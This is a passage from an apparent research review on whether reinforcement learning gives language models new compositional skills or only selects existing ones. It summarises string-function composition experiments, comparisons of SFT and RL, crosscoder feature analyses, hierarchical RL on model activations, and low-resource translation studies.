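Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that ordinary benchmarks make new skills hard to detect. If the starting model can already solve most of the problems with enough attempts, RL gives it little incentive to learn anything new. They therefore designed a task in which they controlled what the model knew before RL.

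The experiment used 25 functions that change a string of letters, with meaningless names such as "func_16". One removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another adds a reversed copy of the string to its end. Applying the first to "book" gives "bok", and applying the second to that gives "bokkob". In the opposite order, the result is "bokob". To work out the result, a model has to know both functions and apply them in the right order.

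Llama 3.1 8B first learned the functions one at a time. It solved problems with the definitions in its prompt, and the researchers then ran SFT on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to memorize what each function name meant. In the second stage, they trained copies of this model in different ways, always without definitions, and tested them on problems that used a separate group of functions from the training problems.

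| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

RL on two-function problems also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never practised on problems with more than two functions. Another language model sorted the answers to three-function problems by type of mistake. More than half of the answers from the other two methods ignored the combination. After RL on two functions, this mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining errors came from getting a single function wrong.

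The researchers compared the pass@k scores of the model from the first stage with those of a model trained by RL on a mix of single functions and pairs. On hard problems with five functions, the RL model led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024, the opposite of the pattern Yue and colleagues found. On problems with one or two functions, the gap shrank with more attempts, as it had on ordinary benchmarks.

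The skill also carried over to Countdown puzzles. The researchers taught a model the basics of Countdown with SFT, then used RL only on the string task. Its accuracy on three-number puzzles was 17% without RL, about 20% after RL on single string functions, and 35% after RL that included pairs of functions. A model trained to combine string functions but not taught the basics of Countdown failed completely.

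This is good evidence that RL taught a procedure general enough to use on new material, but not that it created a new concept in the stricter sense. Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that combines existing abilities to solve previously unsolvable problems, but the model did not learn to recognise any kind of string or function that it could not recognise before.

Even the ability to combine functions may not have been entirely new. Llama had presumably seen many nested functions in code during pretraining. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 examples that each used a single function, which may have taught it to expect only one. If so, RL partly restored an ability that SFT had suppressed, as Jin and colleagues believe it did in the card game. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with the definitions in its prompt, would help settle this.

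The reward was 1 for the right output string and 0 otherwise. As with the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the reward needed no human labels, because a program can find the right string by running the functions. An intrinsic reward might not have worked. For example, a majority vote could easily reward answers that ignore one of the functions if most of the model's answers do so.

### What the model must be able to do first

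Several studies in 2026 used similar tasks but reached different conclusions about how much RL contributes. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of arithmetic problems in which each result feeds into the next. After SFT that included two-part chains, RL on chains of three to five parts produced large improvements. Without any chains in the SFT data, the same RL produced no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

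*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) also found that RL needed SFT first, in a task where strings pass through four functions. RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy. SFT on combinations of functions brought a model to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%. On an easier version, where no function changed the length of the string, SFT reached 48% and RL raised this to about 61%. RL alone failed on both versions even with twice as much training.

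These results may conflict less than they seem to, because RL needs an occasional success to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem. With 16 samples, a model that is right 5% of the time has a 56% chance of producing at least one correct answer, compared with 1.6% for a model that is right 0.1% of the time. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs of functions, which their model sometimes got right, while the other two studies used RL on longer chains. Training on short chains first, whether by SFT or by RL, may help the model succeed often enough on longer chains to learn from them.

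The starting success rate does not explain every disagreement. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) studied models that write small programs by combining basic operations. It concludes that SFT teaches models to combine operations, and that RL can maintain this ability but cannot extend it to deeper combinations. A handful of SFT examples was enough to teach the ability if no shortcut could solve them, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. Yuan and colleagues and *Select and Improve* both found that RL extended combinations to greater depths, so the difference may lie in the task.

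The tasks chosen for RL matter too. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models with RL on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but the gains seldom carried over to problems that required combining two skills. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Yuan and colleagues argue that models failed to combine skills because the training never rewarded them for doing so. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. RL on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but RL on separate skills was not enough to teach a model to combine them.

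It is less clear why RL taught Yuan and colleagues' model to combine functions when SFT on its own correct solutions did not. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* offers one explanation, based on a task where a model simplifies expressions step by step. The model tried new shortcuts that combined steps under both methods, but many of those it produced under SFT were invalid, while RL concentrated on valid, reusable ones. The model reused these combined steps until they formed a stable set, which is closer to a new unit than a one-off combination would be. This depended on pretraining having already organised the basic steps into procedures, since knowing each step was not enough.

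*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) returns to Yuan and colleagues' string functions and finds that RL could separate the steps in multi-step solutions the model had imitated, then recombine them to solve new problems. Training worked best when SFT covered every basic step within longer solutions and the model used RL to practise combinations that the SFT data did not contain.

All these tasks have answers that a program can check, so the rewards are external. Experiments on them don't show whether rewards based on confidence or agreement could teach a model to combine what it knows.

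### Features before and after training

If RL created new concepts, they might show up as new features in the model's activations. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for such features by training two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics data. One copy was trained with SFT on full solutions from a teacher model, and the other with RL. They found similar patterns in a Llama model. The RL was not unsupervised, because the reward depended on correct final answers.

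Features from two separately trained sparse autoencoders are hard to match, because feature 2,026 in one may have nothing to do with feature 2,026 in the other. Shi and colleagues used a sparse crosscoder, which finds one list of features for both models:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W_e^{(i)} h^{(i)} + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{h}^{(i)} = W_d^{(i)} f + b_d^{(i)}$$

These are the formulas of a sparse autoencoder, except that each model $i$ has its own activations and weights while the features $f$ are shared. Each feature $k$ has its own column of weights $W_{d,k}^{(i)}$ for each model. Comparing the sizes of these columns shows which model the feature belongs to:

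$$\text{NRN}_k = \frac{\|W_{d,k}^{\text{trained}}\|_1}{\|W_{d,k}^{\text{start}}\|_1 + \|W_{d,k}^{\text{trained}}\|_1}$$

A feature scores 0.5 if its column is the same size for both models, 0.8 if the column is four times as large for the trained model, and 1 if the feature is found only in the trained model.

Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. But SFT produced many features above 0.8, including some near 1, and a noticeable number near 0, which the model had stopped using. RL produced few at either extreme. This agrees with the evidence that RL preserved more of a Qwen model's circuits than SFT did. The 50 features most specific to the SFT model appeared early in training and mostly stayed the same, while those most specific to the RL model kept changing until near the end.

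The RL models also improved on some tests outside mathematics, and Shi and colleagues tried to find the features responsible. They took questions that the starting model got wrong and the RL model got right, and looked for features that were more active in the RL model on all five tests. They found 50 such features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail between 14% and 46% of the questions, depending on the model and the test. Setting them to a high fixed value in the starting models corrected their answers to between 12.5% and 55.6% of the same questions. Shi and colleagues conclude that the starting models already contained the knowledge and only needed it to be activated, which favours the view that RL selects existing concepts rather than creating new ones.

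However, the features may have more to do with taking tests than with reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, RL raised Qwen3-4B's score from 20.1% to 50.5%. Guessing would score about 20%, so the model may just have learned to choose among options. Qwen2.5-7B already scored 77.6% on this test and gained nothing from RL.

The corrections also need to be compared with chance. On a question with four options, a model that abandons a wrong answer and picks another at random will be right a third of the time, so amplifying any set of features might correct a good number of answers just by disturbing the model. Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect depends on which features are amplified.

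A crosscoder could also miss the kind of change that Yuan and colleagues describe. A model could learn to pass the result of one function to another by connecting existing features in a new way, without any feature becoming specific to the trained model. So the shortage of new features after RL is evidence against many new concepts, but not against new combinations of existing ones. Some of the many new features after SFT may represent only the teacher's style rather than useful concepts.

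### Applying RL to internal states

RL on a language model normally explores by varying one token at a time. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) instead applies RL to a model's activations. In its navigation tasks, an agent has to visit coloured places in a certain order while avoiding walls and other colours. One version uses a grid and the other a simulated four-legged robot.

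The researchers first trained models to predict the actions of expert agents from recordings that had no rewards and no labels for where an agent was heading. In the grid version, probes could still read the current destination from the model's activations, and they became more accurate as the agent's movements gave more evidence of where it was going. Learning to predict one action at a time had led the model to represent a goal that lasted for many actions.

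The researchers then tested whether the model could use this information. They froze it and trained a matrix $U$ for each destination, which changed the activations $e$ partway through the model:

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

When the matrix for "blue" was switched on, for instance, the model headed for the blue place. Switching matrices in new orders produced longer journeys than any in the training data, with a high success rate. The representations therefore had a property that concepts should have, which is that they could be reused in new combinations.

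Training those matrices required labels for the destinations, so the researchers added a second network, the metacontroller, that does not need labels. It reads the activations for a whole recording and learns to generate matrices that help the frozen model predict the actions. The metacontroller learned to keep one matrix for a stretch of time and then switch, and each stretch corresponded to a meaningful goal.

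RL was used last, to learn how to steer the model through the metacontroller, with a reward only for completing the whole journey. Steering this way makes the search much shorter. A journey of 20 moves with four possible directions each has about a trillion possible sequences of moves. If the journey has four stages and there are six colours, it has only 1,296 possible sequences of destinations. Kobayashi and colleagues report that their method learned tasks on which ordinary RL failed.

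The reward needed no human labels, but it was for a set task, so robotics researchers would not call it unsupervised. The concepts came from an earlier stage with no reward, in which prediction produced the representation of heading for a colour. RL then found new sequences of such goals. These are the roles that the first position gives to prediction and RL, although here the combination allowed the agent to solve tasks it could not solve before.

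The result provides little evidence about whether RL could create an abstraction that training on prediction had not produced, since RL could act only through controls that the metacontroller had already learned. The researchers also built every task from separate destinations, which the experts pursued one at a time, whereas ordinary text does not divide so neatly into stages.

### Learning to use a description

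RL can also improve how a model uses information in its prompt, which can look like learning the information itself. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate languages that have very little written material. Each prompt contained dictionary entries for the words in the sentence, a few translated examples and, where available, passages from a grammar book.

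The SFT version learned to predict the reference translation. The RL version wrote out its reasoning and a translation. Its reward was the translation's chrF score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how many short sequences of characters the translation shares with the reference. People had translated many of the training sentences, so this was not unsupervised RL.

The researchers trained the models on four varieties of Romansh, which is spoken in Switzerland, and seven other languages. They then tested the models on five unrelated languages, including Kalamang, Wolof and Guarani. The table gives chrF scores for Qwen3-4B-Base and uses the Romansh varieties to represent the training languages. "Reference material" means the dictionary entries, examples and grammar passages.

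| | Trained varieties, with reference material | Trained varieties, without | New languages, with reference material | New languages, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| SFT | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| RL | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

SFT kept most of its lead on the training languages when the reference material was missing, so it had stored more of those languages in the model's weights. RL did better on new languages, but only with the reference material in the prompt. Without it, the RL model scored slightly below the starting model. For a Kalamang sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold", the RL model wrote "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold" with a dictionary and "Rustam sees and hears the sound" without one.

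The comparison probably exaggerates RL's advantage over SFT in training a model to use a description. The SFT model scored only 0.01 on Kachin, one of the new languages, so low that it may have been writing in the wrong language. It also did better on average without the reference material than with it. On Kalamang, the starting model scored 0.26, the SFT model 0.29, and the RL model 0.35.

The models made little use of the grammar passages. The researchers removed one kind of material at a time from both the training and test prompts and repeated the RL training. For translation from English into Kalamang, the score fell from 0.35 to 0.26 without the dictionary and to 0.27 without the translated examples, but only to 0.33 without the grammar passages. The model had mainly learned to look up words and follow examples rather than apply abstract rules from a description.

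Practice with the material improved the score. A model trained by RL without the material scored 0.28 on Kalamang when the test included it, barely above the starting model's 0.26. Training with the material added another 0.07. RL therefore strengthened a skill that works across languages, but did not teach the model Kalamang. Similarly, a model trained this way might correctly translate a sentence about a dorrick with a dictionary entry in its prompt, but not know what a dorrick is without the entry.
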